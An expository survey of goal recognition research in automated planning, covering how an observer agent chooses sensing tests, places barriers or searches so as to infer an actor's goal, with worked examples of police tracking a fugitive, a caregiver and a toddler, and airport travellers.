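Suppose a man has carried out an attack in a city centre and wants to leave by plane, train or bus. The police have fixed cameras at a few points and a drone they can send anywhere. They can set up only one roadblock, so they need to know where he is going before they place it. This example comes from *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018). Another paper called *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses it to work out what the police should check.

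Shvo and McIlraith's observer has no other work to do. It keeps a list of goals that are still possible and plans tests to shorten the list. The problem has four parts:

⟨Σ, I, 𝒢, τ⟩

Σ contains the facts that can be true or false and the actions open to each agent. I describes the starting situation, once for the actor and once for the observer, who may know less about it. 𝒢 is the list of candidate goals, and τ is the observer's plan. The plan can include sensing actions, such as looking through the drone's camera, and the actions that make them possible, such as flying the drone to the zoo. It can also branch, so that what the police do next depends on what the camera shows. A program that produces branching plans is called a conditional planner.

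Carrying out τ produces observations, which the observer uses for ordinary goal recognition. As in Ramírez and Geffner's first method, the observer keeps a goal if at least one lowest-cost plan for it fits everything seen so far. An observation can be an action, a fact or both. For example, a drone may see where the man is without seeing how he got there.

The observer's aim is hard to state in a form that a planner can use. Planners search for ways to make a fact true, but the police want to know which fact the man is trying to make true. As Shvo and McIlraith point out, if the planner's goal were certainty that he is at the airport, the police could achieve it by taking him there by helicopter.

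### What a test can establish

A simple test consists of a sensing action and the conditions that must hold before the observer can perform it. To test whether the man is at the zoo, the police must first get the drone there. The outcome is either that he is there or that he isn't.

An outcome refutes a goal if no plan for that goal, however long, fits the outcome and the earlier observations. For example, if the police learn that every road to the airport is closed, this refutes the goal of reaching the airport.

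An outcome confirms a goal if at least one optimal plan for that goal fits the outcome. This is much weaker than the everyday meaning of "confirm", because one outcome can confirm several goals. Seeing the man in the city centre at the start confirms all three. The observer learns more from the goals that an outcome does not confirm, because the observer eliminates those as well as the refuted ones.

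Suppose the drone sees him at the zoo, which is on a shortest route to the airport but not on any shortest route to the train or bus station. This supports the airport as his goal, and the observer rules out both stations by assuming that he takes a shortest route. Without that assumption, the stations would remain possible, because he could still turn round and go to one.

### Landmarks as a guide to testing

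Shvo and McIlraith use landmarks to choose tests, because checking directly which goals each possible outcome would confirm could take a lot of computation. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches a given goal. In their example, the way to the airport leads past the library and then the zoo, so being at the library and being at the zoo are both landmarks for the airport.

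If an outcome is a landmark of one goal but not of another, it weakly eliminates the second goal. Seeing the man at the library therefore weakly eliminates both stations.

The elimination is weak because an optimal plan can include facts that aren't landmarks. Suppose two equally short routes led to the train station, one of them past the library. The library wouldn't be a landmark for the station, because he could take the other route. Seeing him at the library would weakly eliminate the station even though he might be on his way to it. This need not cause a mistake, because landmarks are only used to choose what to test. Goals are dropped by a separate goal recogniser, and Ramírez and Geffner's would keep the station.

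Landmarks are most useful where every plan has to pass through the same bottleneck, and the open airport hall has none. A traveller can reach the right exit by many paths, and apart from her starting square, the only square they all share is the exit itself. Testing for that landmark would reveal her goal only when she arrived. She must also stand on one of the squares beside the exit just before she reaches it, but Shvo and McIlraith leave out either-or landmarks like this.

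### Choosing and carrying out a test

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Extract the landmarks of every candidate goal.
2. Select the landmarks that belong to the fewest goals. Being at the library is one of these if it is a landmark only for the airport.
3. Have a conditional planner find a way to reach and sense one of them. For this step, Shvo and McIlraith add an artificial fact called "done" and make it the planner's goal. They also add an artificial action for each selected landmark, which makes "done" true but is available only if the landmark holds.
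4. Carry out the plan, for example by flying the drone to the library and looking.
5. Add the outcome to the observations and rerun the goal recogniser.

If the drone sees the man at the library, only the airport remains as a possible goal. If it doesn't, the artificial action stays unavailable and the plan fails to reach "done". Shvo and McIlraith accept plans that might fail this way, because the police can't know in advance what the drone will see.

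The police learn very little from seeing an empty street outside the library, because the man may not have arrived yet or may have already passed. Evidence that lasts is easier to test for. In one of Shvo and McIlraith's test domains, the observer checks whether the actor has taken a key, and it can still do this some time after the key is gone.

The rule for selecting landmarks ignores both this difference and when the actor should reach each landmark. The police could send the drone straight to the airport, because being at the airport is a landmark only for that goal. Shvo and McIlraith suggest that a later version could test first for the landmarks that the actor should reach first.

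Choosing landmarks that belong to the fewest goals can also waste tests. A positive result rules out many goals, but most results will be negative. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals and every test is reliable. Checking one goal at a time takes 4.4 tests on average. If the observer could always find a landmark shared by half of the remaining goals, it would need only three tests. Shvo and McIlraith note that an observer with a probability for each goal could choose tests by the information it expects to gain, as Mirsky and colleagues choose questions.

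Gall and colleagues also object that the algorithm always prefers the test that distinguishes more goals, even if another test is about to become impossible. If the man could be on a bus within minutes, the police should check the bus station before the airport and the train station.

### Keeping the observer from interfering

Shvo and McIlraith normally require that every plan the actor could have used to achieve any of the candidate goals still works while the observer carries out its own plan. This rules out the barrier in the airport hall, which closes off some of the traveller's paths. They accept that such barriers can be useful for recognition, but they treat observer plans that use them as a different kind.

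To enforce the rule, they remove every observer action whose effects include making a landmark of any candidate goal true or false. They do this before planning starts, and describe it as the most restrictive method for the observer and the least disruptive for the actor.

The filter can still miss some interference. Suppose the actor could reach its goal with either of two keys. Neither holding the first key nor holding the second is a landmark, because the actor could use the other. The filter would therefore allow one action that takes the first key from the actor and another that takes the second. An observer that needed both keys to reach its test could leave the actor with no way to reach the goal.

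The filter can also remove harmless actions. If the actor needs a door to be open to reach its goal, the open door is a landmark, so the filter prevents the observer from opening it, even though this would only make the actor's task easier.

To test the planner without the filter, Shvo and McIlraith gave the observer actions that could make goals impossible to achieve. The observer could change locks and steal keys in one domain, shut down servers and delete files in another, and break vehicles in a third. The planner produced plans that "refuted" goals by making them unachievable whenever it could.

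A planner can reach "done" more reliably by making a goal impossible than by testing whether the actor is pursuing it. Looking through the drone's camera may or may not reach "done", whereas destroying the only vehicle always does. The result is correct by the definition of refutation, since no plan for the goal remains. But the observer has learned only that the actor can't achieve that goal, and it may have ruled out the one the actor was pursuing.

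Shvo and McIlraith deliberately created this problem by making "done" an effect of the harmful actions. The experiment therefore shows how a planner can exploit a badly specified goal, but not how often this would happen in practice. The filter removed those actions from the planner's options.

### How hard the planning can be

Shvo and McIlraith state that deciding whether an observer plan exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed by even the best algorithm grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. The result comes from Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004).

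The difficulty comes from the number of situations the planner may have to consider. With n facts that can each be true or false, the world has 2ⁿ states. An observer that can't tell which state the world is in must track a set of possible states, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such sets. Three facts give 8 states and 256 sets, while five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets.

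The 2-EXPTIME result seems to overstate how hard this problem is. Rintanen proves it for actions that can have several possible effects. For actions with predictable effects, he shows that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory it needs can grow exponentially. The actions in Shvo and McIlraith's problem are all predictable, and the observer's uncertainty comes from not knowing the starting situation. EXPSPACE problems are no harder than 2-EXPTIME ones, and probably easier, but large ones can still be far beyond any computer. Rintanen's results are also about plans that are certain to succeed, while Shvo and McIlraith accept plans that may fail.

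In Shvo and McIlraith's experiments, a conditional planner called PO-PRP found every observer plan in less than three seconds. The problems were easy because each plan needed to include only one test. They warn that planning could take much longer on larger problems.

### Results in seven domains

Shvo and McIlraith tested the algorithm on 15 problems in each of seven domains. The domains were the police example and six standard goal recognition benchmarks. In the intrusion domain, an attacker breaks into servers and the observer inspects their logs. In the grid domain, the actor collects keys to get through locked areas, and the observer moves around to check which keys are gone. The other four benchmarks involve moving goods or people, and the observer inspects warehouse records or contacts airport control towers.

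Shvo and McIlraith revealed the actor's actions one at a time. At each stage, the active observer planned and carried out a test, while the passive observer saw only the actions. Both observers used a recogniser by Vered and colleagues that ranks the goals by probability and discards those that the landmarks make unlikely. Shvo and McIlraith also tried Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser, but it took tens or hundreds of seconds on the larger problems.

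The table gives average convergence, the share of the actor's plan remaining when the observer settled on the right goal. The last column estimates how many actions earlier the active observer settled, by multiplying the difference in convergence by the average number of actions.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Actions | Active | Passive | Lead in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 15 | 11.5 | 79.4% | 66.3% | 1.5 |
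| Grid | 7.5 | 19.2 | 51.7% | 40.2% | 2.2 |
| Logistics | 10 | 18.7 | 61.4% | 48.3% | 2.4 |
| Terrorist (the police example) | 6 | 7.3 | 90.3% | 84.8% | 0.4 |
| Depots | 8.5 | 24.1 | 52.4% | 37.8% | 3.5 |
| DWR (dock robots) | 6.5 | 38.6 | 65.9% | 44.1% | 8.4 |
| Zenotravel | 7.5 | 13.3 | 73.2% | 62.7% | 1.4 |

The active observer settled on a goal earlier than the passive observer in every domain. The difference was smallest in the police example, where the passive observer knew the goal after about one action.

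Convergence doesn't measure how far the observer has narrowed the list of possible goals before settling on one. In the grid domain, after a fifth of the actions, an average of 10 per cent of the wrong goals remained for the active observer and 80 per cent for the passive one, or less than one wrong goal compared with about five. If the police needed a single answer before placing their roadblock, they would still have to wait until the last wrong goal was eliminated.

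It is surprising that testing helped at all in this comparison. The recogniser has a full description of the actor's starting situation and, assuming the recorded actions are complete, of everything the actor has done since. It can therefore work out where the actor is now without a drone, so a test that truthfully reported the present situation would add no information.

The most likely explanation is the way Shvo and McIlraith simulated the tests. If the landmark being tested belonged to the actor's true goal, their program chose a positive or negative outcome at random. Otherwise the outcome was always negative. They don't mention making the outcome depend on whether the actor had reached the landmark, so a simulated drone could have reported the man at the zoo while he was still in the city centre.

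The convergence figure for the police example suggests that this did happen. The problems averaged 7.3 actions, so an observer that always waits for at least one action can't average more than about 86 per cent. The active observer averaged 90.3 per cent, so in some problems it must have settled on the right goal before the man had moved. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how much earlier a real drone would reveal his goal.

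The simulated tests also never gave misleading results. Even if the man's route to the train station passed a landmark that belonged only to the airport, a test there would have come back negative.

Shvo and McIlraith also didn't count the time a test takes. They acknowledge that an active observer might lose its advantage once this time is included, and Gall and colleagues make the same criticism. In the police example, the active observer's lead was less than half of one action. If the man took ten minutes to get from one point on the map to the next, the drone would have about four minutes to reach the library and look before losing that lead.

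All of the actors followed optimal plans, so neither recogniser discarded the true goal. This favours a method that eliminates any goal the actor seems to be approaching inefficiently. If the man went past the library to collect something before catching a train, the observer would conclude that he was going to the airport. If he knew about the drone, he might take that route deliberately to mislead the observer. Shvo and McIlraith suggest handling noisy observations by using test outcomes to weight the goals instead of eliminating them, which would also make a single detour less damaging.

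### When the observations stop

Tests are easier to justify if the observer can no longer see what the actor is doing. In the grid, logistics and police domains, Shvo and McIlraith stopped the observations at a random point while more than one goal was still possible. This could represent a power failure that disables the city's cameras or a lost connection with a control tower.

After that, the passive observer's list of goals never changed, while the active observer kept planning new tests and eventually identified the true goal. A truthful test could add information here because the observer could no longer work out the actor's situation from its past actions.

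Shvo and McIlraith don't report how many tests this took. Their simulation also made success very likely, because any test for a landmark of the true goal could come back positive, however late the observer ran it. Real police might have only one chance to see the man pass the library. If he passed before the drone arrived, they could watch all day without seeing him. Observers in the other two domains have better prospects, since a key may still be missing, or an entry still in the warehouse log, when they check later.

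### Using the goal to block the actor

The police want to recognise the man's goal so that they can stop him. Landmarks also help with counterplanning, which is planning to prevent an opponent from reaching its goal. Every plan for the goal has to pass through every landmark, so the police need to block only one that he hasn't reached yet.

Pozanco and colleagues first use a goal recogniser to find the most likely goal. They then list the landmarks that the actor still has to reach and the observer could block, and calculate how soon the actor and the observer could reach each one. The observer goes to the first landmark on the actor's way that it can reach no later than the actor.

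In Shvo and McIlraith's version of the example, the drone sees the man at the library, the recogniser concludes that he is going to the airport, and the police set up their roadblock at the zoo. The rule against interference applies only while they are finding out where he is going.

The police have to decide how long to watch before they act. Pozanco and colleagues tested this on a map with 50 points and 10 possible destinations. They ran their method after the police had seen different shares of the man's plan, and averaged the results over ten problems:

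| Share of the plan seen | Right destination identified | Man stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Watching for longer helped the police identify his destination, but it also left them fewer places to stop him. With only ten problems, a difference of 0.1 is one problem, so the best time to act is uncertain. On a smaller map with 20 points and four destinations, the police stopped him in 0.6 of the problems after seeing 10 per cent of his plan and in 0.9 after seeing 70 per cent, when he had almost completed his journey.

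On the larger map, the police sometimes stopped him without identifying the right destination. This is possible because one landmark can lie on the way to several goals. If every route to the airport and the train station crosses the same bridge, the police can block it without knowing which of the two he wants. Shvo and McIlraith also note that an observer can start to help or hinder the actor before narrowing the list to one goal. They suggest that a planner could weigh further tests against acting immediately, but leave this for later work.

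In *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022), the observer starts moving before it has inferred the goal. The method combines goal recognition with planning centroids, which are states with a low average distance to several possible goals. For example, the police could wait at a point close to both stations and the airport and still have time to reach whichever one the man chose.

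In the 2018 experiments, the man never changed his plan or his goal, even after the police blocked his way. A real fugitive who saw a roadblock on the way to the airport might turn round and take the train. Pozanco and colleagues would treat this as a new problem, so the police would have to work out where he was going again from the start.

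## Blocking paths while the actor is moving

A toddler arrives at a playground and runs off without listening to her caregiver. She is heading toward both a sand pit and a tall slide that is dangerous for small children, so the caregiver can't tell which one she wants. The caregiver needs to catch her before she reaches the slide, but stopping her on the way to the sand pit would cause a tantrum.

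Gall and colleagues use this example to introduce active goal recognition design, in which the observer changes the surroundings after the actor has started moving. A designer could have built a wall between the two areas in advance. The caregiver can get the same result by stepping into the middle of the path, which makes the toddler go left or right and so reveal where she is heading. Unlike the police with their roadblock, the caregiver isn't trying to stop the toddler from getting there.

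### A barrier that costs the actor nothing

In this model, the observer and the actor take turns, and each immediately sees what the other has done. Every action has a predictable effect. The actor follows an optimal plan to her goal and is either unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. She doesn't anticipate barriers, but if one blocks her plan, she immediately switches to another that is equally good.

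The observer must not change the lowest cost of reaching any goal the actor might still be pursuing. It can remove some of her lowest-cost plans, as long as at least one remains for each of those goals. The barrier in front of the airport entrance satisfies this rule, but a barrier across a passage that every shortest path to one exit uses would break it. Shvo and McIlraith's rule is stricter, because their observer has to leave every plan intact.

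The rule protects only the goals still on the observer's list. If the actor takes one wasteful step on the way to her real goal, the observer removes that goal from its list and may then lengthen the route to it. If a toddler steps back to pick up a ball, the observer could end up with no goals on its list.

### Why counting steps is not enough

Offline designers usually try to reduce worst-case distinctiveness, the longest distance an actor can go without revealing her goal. Gall and colleagues show that designers who do this can overlook a useful intervention. Their example has three equally likely goals, which in the playground could be the sand pit, the slide and some swings.

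Suppose the sand pit is six steps from the gate, on one of the two shortest routes to the slide. The other route shares its first six steps with the route to the swings. If the caregiver closes the link between the sand pit and the slide, a child who wants the sand pit reveals her goal with her first step. But a child who wants the slide or the swings can still take six steps without revealing which, so worst-case distinctiveness doesn't change. A designer relying on that measure would therefore leave the link open.

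The improvement does show up in expected-case distinctiveness, the average length of the ambiguous part of the actor's path. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh had proposed this measure for environments where actions have unpredictable effects. In the playground, it falls from 6 steps to (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4 steps.

However, this average does not account for how much time remains once the goal is clear. Gall and colleagues give another example with three equally likely goals, A, B and C. A is three steps away, and B and C are each four steps away. An actor heading for A has two routes. One reveals her goal after the first step, while the other could also lead to B until she reaches A. An actor heading for C also has two routes, one that reveals her goal after the first step and one after the third.

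The observer can close the ambiguous route to A by removing action a1, or the ambiguous route to C by removing action a2.

| Intervention | Goal affected | Average steps before recognition | Average fraction of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a1 | A, three steps away | 2, falling to 1 | 2/3, falling to 1/3 |
| Remove a2 | C, four steps away | 2, falling to 1 | 1/2, falling to 1/4 |

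Each removal saves one step on average, and both help equally when the actor is heading for B, so they have the same expected-case distinctiveness. But only the removal of a1 guarantees that the observer will know the goal before the actor reaches it.

Gall and colleagues therefore measure the expected fraction of the plan that the actor has completed when the observer recognises her goal. For goal A, the actor is equally likely to take either route, so the fraction is

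½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = ⅔

For goal A, removing a1 leaves only the route that reveals the goal after one of three steps, so the fraction falls to ⅓. For goal C, the fraction starts at ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½, and removing a2 lowers it to ¼. The reduction is larger for A, so the observer should remove a1 first.

Before any intervention, the fraction averaged over all three goals is 23/36, or about 0.64. Removing a1 lowers it by 1/36 more than removing a2 does. This small difference matters when the observer has time to remove only one of them.

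When the observer settles on the right goal, this fraction is one minus convergence. Shvo and McIlraith only report convergence, whereas Gall and colleagues try to minimise the fraction.

Dividing by the length of the plan gives more weight to nearby goals, which isn't always what the observer wants. Gall and colleagues imagine a wildlife photographer who needs to know which stream an animal will drink from. Suppose one barrier would reveal one step earlier that the animal is heading for a stream four steps away, and another would reveal five steps earlier that it is heading for a stream 40 steps away. The first reduces the fraction by 1/4 and the second by only 1/8. But if the photographer needs ten steps' warning to set up the camera, learning that the animal is heading for the nearby stream is useless.

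The fraction also weights the slide and the sand pit only by their probabilities, although a late warning about the slide is worse. Gall and colleagues leave the scoring function open, so a user could give the slide more weight or count the steps remaining.

### Arriving in time

An observer on the ground also has to reach the place it wants to block. Gall and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the actor walks down a corridor towards two possible goals, one on each side. The observer moves at the same speed as the actor and can block certain squares when it is next to them. Blocking the nearer square, I-1, would force the actor to turn after one step. Blocking I-2, which is further along, would let her reach I-1 before turning.

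I-1 would be the better square to block if the actor stayed still while the observer moved, but the actor will enter it before the observer can get there. Setting out for I-1 therefore achieves nothing and may use up the moves needed to reach I-2. An observer that takes account of time goes to I-2 from the start.

The airport hall shows how quickly a barrier loses its value. There are 15 shortest paths to each exit. Suppose the traveller chooses one of them at random, and an attendant puts a barrier directly in front of her if she is still walking straight ahead. She then has to step sideways, which reveals her exit. The expected fraction depends on when the attendant arrives:

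| When the barrier goes up | Expected fraction completed at recognition |
|---|---|
| Before her first step | 0.17 |
| After her first step | 0.28 |
| After her second step | 0.34 |
| After her third step | 0.38 |
| Never | 0.39 |

Delaying the barrier by one step halves its benefit, partly because a third of travellers have already turned by then. A delay of three steps removes almost all of the benefit.

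### Searching the moves ahead

To choose an intervention, the observer builds a search tree by simulating each action it could take, each response the actor could make, and each action it could take after that. It follows every branch until only one goal is possible, then scores the result, for example by the fraction of the plan completed.

The program then works backwards from the scores. When it is the observer's turn, it takes the lowest score available, because the observer can choose its own action. When it is the actor's turn, it takes an average weighted by how likely she is to make each move. The value e of a situation s is therefore:

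e(s) = ρ(s), if only one goal remains

e(s) = minₐ Σ_b P(b) · e(s after a and b), otherwise

Here ρ is the scoring function, a is an observer action and b is an actor action. This structure lets the observer value a manoeuvre that reveals nothing immediately but sets up a useful barrier for later, which was not possible with Bisson's one-reaction calculation.

The probabilities come from counting the actor's remaining cheapest plans, all of which the observer treats as equally likely. If N(G) is the number of cheapest plans for goal G before the actor moves, and N′(G) is the number still open after she makes move b, then:

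P(b | G) = N′(G) / N(G)

P(G | b) = P(G) · P(b | G) / P(b)

P(b) is the average of P(b | G) over the goals, weighted by their current probabilities. If a goal has no optimal plan left, its probability becomes zero and the observer drops it.

In the hall, each exit has 15 shortest paths, ten of which begin with a step ahead. That step therefore has a probability of 2/3 under both goals and leaves the odds even. The other five paths to the right exit begin with a step to the right, but none of the shortest paths to the left exit do. If the actor steps right first, the observer therefore rules out the left exit, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's cost formula, with β at 1, still gave it a probability of 0.19.

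Unlike the cost formula, this method accounts for the number of shortest paths to each goal. But the assumption that all these paths are equally likely can be misleading. It implies that only one traveller in 15 walks straight to the far wall before turning. Real people may prefer routes with fewer turns, and the observer takes longest to identify the goal on this route. If everyone took it, the expected fraction without a barrier would be 0.83 instead of 0.39.

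Gall and colleagues also show that a barrier can make an otherwise ambiguous step informative. In another grid, the observer can block two squares, one on each side of the actor's path. After it blocks one of them, six optimal plans remain for the first goal and ten for the second. The actor then steps onto a square that lies on the way to both goals, which leaves three plans for the first and six for the second. The step had a probability of 3/6 under the first goal and 6/10 under the second, so if the goals were equally likely before the step, their probabilities are now 5/11 and 6/11.

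The observer then blocks the other square, which leaves three plans for each goal, and it learns nothing new from the actor's next step. If the observer had blocked the squares in the opposite order, the odds would have been reversed, even though the actor and the barriers would have ended up in the same places. The program therefore has to track its belief as well as the positions. Gall and colleagues show that the problem can be written as a POMDP in which only the actor's goal is hidden.

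This tree averages over the actor's moves, whereas a chess program's tree assumes that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. Suppose one barrier reveals the goal after a fifth of the plan for nine actors in ten, but only on arrival for the tenth. A different barrier always reveals it after two fifths. On average, the first barrier reveals the goal after 0.28 of the plan and the second after 0.40, so Gall and colleagues' observer chooses the first. An observer preparing for the worst would choose the second, because an opponent could always behave like the tenth actor.

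Averaging suits a toddler who isn't thinking about her caregiver. Gall and colleagues suggest that the same program could handle an opponent if it gave more probability to ambiguous moves and less to revealing ones, but they didn't test this.

### How quickly the search grows

In each cycle of the full algorithm, the observer counts the actor's optimal plans, searches the tree, carries out the best intervention, watches the actor's next move and updates its probabilities. If no intervention is better than any other, the observer does nothing. The algorithm stops when only one goal remains.

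To count the plans, the program searches outwards from the actor until it has found every optimal path to every goal. It then works back from each goal, adding up the counts. For example, if a square leads to three others that have one, two and no optimal plans to a goal, it has three plans.

An intervention can invalidate any of these counts, so the program has to recompute them throughout the tree. It skips this step when the observer only moves or waits, since neither affects the actor's paths.

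The number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of turns the program simulates. If the observer had five actions and the actor had two, each round would multiply the number of branches by ten, and six rounds would produce a million. The search can always stop by the time needed to reach the second-furthest goal, because an actor still walking at that point must be going to the furthest one.

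Gall and colleagues tested the algorithm in three kinds of problem, each with two, three or four candidate goals:

| Domain | Layout | What the observer can block | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grids | Each square has a 20% chance of being an obstacle | Selected open squares next to it | 531 |
| Room grids | Walls with randomly placed openings | Selected open squares next to it | 44 |
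| Logistics | Trucks deliver packages over a network of locations | Connections from its current location | 1,120 |

In the grids, each remaining open square had a 30 per cent chance of being one the observer could block. In the logistics problems, the observer moved around the network like a truck, and each goal was to deliver one package to a particular place.

As expected, the running time rose exponentially with the distance to the second-furthest goal. The number of goals had a smaller effect. The size of the map matters little if the distances stay the same, because the program explores only the part of the map it needs to find the optimal plans.

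The reported problems involved short journeys, with the second-furthest goal at most five steps away on the grids and six in the logistics network. Even so, some of the logistics problems took up to ten seconds to solve on a 3.16 GHz processor, which would probably be too slow for a caregiver deciding where to stand.

Gall and colleagues discarded the many generated problems in which no intervention could help, so the results don't show how often a blocking observer would be useful. The tests of the full algorithm measured only its running time, not how much earlier it recognised the goal than a passive observer would.

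### Searching with a time limit

Gall and colleagues also developed a faster version that chooses each intervention within a fixed time. It first simulates only the actor's most likely move at each point, then repeats the search with more of her possible moves. When time runs out, the observer uses the result of the last completed search, or does nothing if no search has been completed.

The program uses the shortcut only when it simulates the future. After a real move, it updates its probabilities in full, so an unlikely move doesn't cause it to lose track of the goal.

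They ran each problem ten times with each candidate goal as the true one, with limits of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 milliseconds per decision. Longer limits improved the results, but only once the program had nearly 20 per cent of the time needed for the full search. In the logistics problems, it needed more than 130 per cent of that time to reliably recover over half of the quality it had lost. It can take longer than the full search because it explores parts of the same tree several times.

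The benefit of intervening seems modest in these problems. With the shortest limits relative to the size of the problem, the program could only leave the surroundings alone. Even then, the average fraction of the plan completed before it recognised the goal appears to have been no more than about 15 per cent higher than with the full search. If the best possible observer recognised the goal after 40 per cent of the plan, an idle one would recognise it after at most about 46 per cent. However, the average includes some actors whose goal no barrier could have revealed sooner.

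On the grids, the time-limited program lost more quality when the goals were further away, but in the logistics network it lost more when they were closer. Gall and colleagues suspect that an observer on a grid can easily change direction after a mistake, while one in the network may have to commit to a route, and a short journey leaves little time to recover.

The paper proposes several improvements without implementing them. The program could reuse results when different sequences of observer moves lead to the same situation. It could also stop evaluating an intervention as soon as its accumulated score is worse than the best one found so far, much as chess programs skip moves that can't change their choice.

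A more promising idea is to limit how far ahead the program looks, since distance is the main reason the search is slow. It would then have to estimate the score in situations where several goals are still possible. Gall and colleagues suggest estimating the fraction for each goal as

(steps taken + H × steps remaining) / total steps

and averaging over the goals. H is the entropy of the goal probabilities, so the more uncertain the observer is, the later it expects to recognise the goal.

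This formula needs adjusting when there are more than two goals. With three equally likely goals, the entropy is 1.58 bits, or 1.10 if the program uses natural logarithms. With either value, the formula estimates that recognition happens after the actor has arrived. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, as Bisson does in his provocation score, would keep the estimate within the length of the plan.

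### Choosing a blocking plan in advance

A simpler approach is to prepare the observer's plans before the actor sets off. In *Goal Elicitation Planning* (Amos-Binks and Cardona-Rivera, 2020), the observer blocks a square by standing in it. The paper's example is a grid with five rows and six columns, where the actor starts at the left end of the middle row and heads for one of the two corners on the right. She can walk five steps along the middle row before she has to turn, so worst-case distinctiveness is 5.

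The observer starts two steps from the fourth square of that row. The actor moves first and reaches the third square in two steps, but by then the observer is standing in the fourth. The actor has to turn at the third square, and worst-case distinctiveness falls to 2.

To find such plans, the program identifies the actions whose removal would reduce worst-case distinctiveness. For each action, it uses an ordinary planner to find a way for the observer to make that action impossible. It keeps the plan only if the observer can finish before the actor needs the action on her most ambiguous route.

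Amos-Binks and Cardona-Rivera tested this on five small grid problems, which they modified so that two agents couldn't occupy the same square. They report that the method matched offline design in four, but in two of those neither method could improve anything. In the other two, both reduced worst-case distinctiveness by one step. In the fifth problem, offline design helped, but the observer couldn't reach the right square in time.

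When the actor could take up to two more steps than necessary, the method matched offline design in the fifth problem as well. This depends on the actor using the extra steps, because the observer still arrives too late if she goes directly to her goal.

Gall and colleagues object that once this observer has chosen a plan, it can't respond to what the actor does. It will keep walking towards a square even if she has turned away and will never cross it. It also can't make a new plan after finishing the first one. With two goals this may not matter, because turning aside usually reveals which one she wants. With three goals, her turn might rule out only one, and the observer would need a different barrier to distinguish the other two.

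Because it focuses on the worst case, the observer also stops acting as soon as the actor leaves her most ambiguous route, even if another barrier could still make her reveal her goal sooner. Gall and colleagues' observer reconsiders its choice after every step, but it has to search an exponentially growing tree. Gall and colleagues didn't test the two methods on the same problems, so it isn't clear how often this flexibility is worth the extra computation.

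Gall and colleagues' method also requires the observer to see every step. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a difference from their own work, because the interventions in Gall's method break ties between paths but don't gather information about where the actor is. If the toddler ran behind a hedge, the caregiver would have to find her before working out where to stand.

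## Searching for an actor that is out of sight

Once the toddler is behind the hedge, her caregiver has to choose where to look and will find most of those places empty. Zhang and colleagues designed their probabilistic model for this kind of search. Their observer moves, sees only part of its surroundings, and tries to identify the actor's goal as early as possible.

### One monitor, two goals

Their simplest example has a green goal and a purple goal. The observer knows where the actor starts and can put a monitor on one square. The monitor triggers if the actor crosses that square, and the observer gets no other information. One square it could choose is on the best routes to both goals. Another is on the way to green, after the two routes separate.

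The example has no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative. Suppose both goals are equally likely. The branch square triggers with probability 0.8 if the actor wants green and 0.1 if it wants purple. The shared square triggers with probability 0.9 either way.

| Monitor on | Outcome | Chance of this outcome | Green afterwards | Purple afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch square | Triggers | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
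| Branch square | Stays silent | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Shared square | Triggers | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared square | Stays silent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the monitor on the branch square, the observer's belief in green averages 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.75, when the actor is heading for green. The same holds for purple, so the observer's expected belief in the true goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.75. With the monitor on the shared square, that expected belief stays at 0.5, even though the observer is twice as likely to detect the actor there.

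Almost half of the improvement comes from the times when nothing happens. If the observer went back to even odds at those times instead of learning from them, its expected belief in the true goal would be only 0.64.

Silence is weaker evidence if the monitor is unreliable. If it missed half of the actors who crossed the branch square, silence would lower the probability of green to 0.39 instead of 0.18. Searchers faced this problem after an Air France jet disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009. Two years of searching failed before French investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a probability map that took the earlier searches into account, as their paper *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes. The next search used the map and found the wreck after one week of searching under water. A comment on the paper, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of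 Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), notes that an earlier acoustic search seems to have covered the crash site without detecting the wreck. Searchers who had ruled out that area would not have found it.

### Tracking position and goal together

A moving observer has to interpret a series of views, some that show the actor and some that don't. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the observer keeps a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of actor position and goal. The observer updates this belief in two stages after each step.

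It first predicts where the actor has gone:

j⁻(s, g) = Σ P(s | s′, g) · j(s′, g), summed over s′

Here j(s′, g) is the previous probability that the actor was at s′ and wanted goal g. The observer's model of the actor gives P(s | s′, g), the probability that an actor with goal g moves from s′ to s.

The observer then corrects the prediction using what it saw:

j(s, g) = α · P(o | s, u) · j⁻(s, g)

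In this formula, u is the observer's own position and direction, o is what it saw (which can be "nothing"), and α makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer gets its belief in a goal by adding up the joint probabilities for that goal over all positions.

Suppose the toddler disappears behind the middle of the hedge, with the slide to the left and the sand pit to the right. The caregiver thinks the two goals are equally likely. In each step, the toddler moves one spot towards her goal with probability 0.8 and stays where she is with probability 0.2. After one step, the caregiver looks at the spot on the left and finds it empty.

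| Position and goal | At the start | Predicted | After the empty look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, slide | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Middle, slide | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Middle, sand pit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Right, sand pit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The probability that the slide is the toddler's goal has fallen from 0.50 to 0.17, although the caregiver hasn't seen her since she disappeared. If the caregiver had kept separate beliefs about the toddler's position and her goal, finding the spot empty would have changed only the belief about her position.

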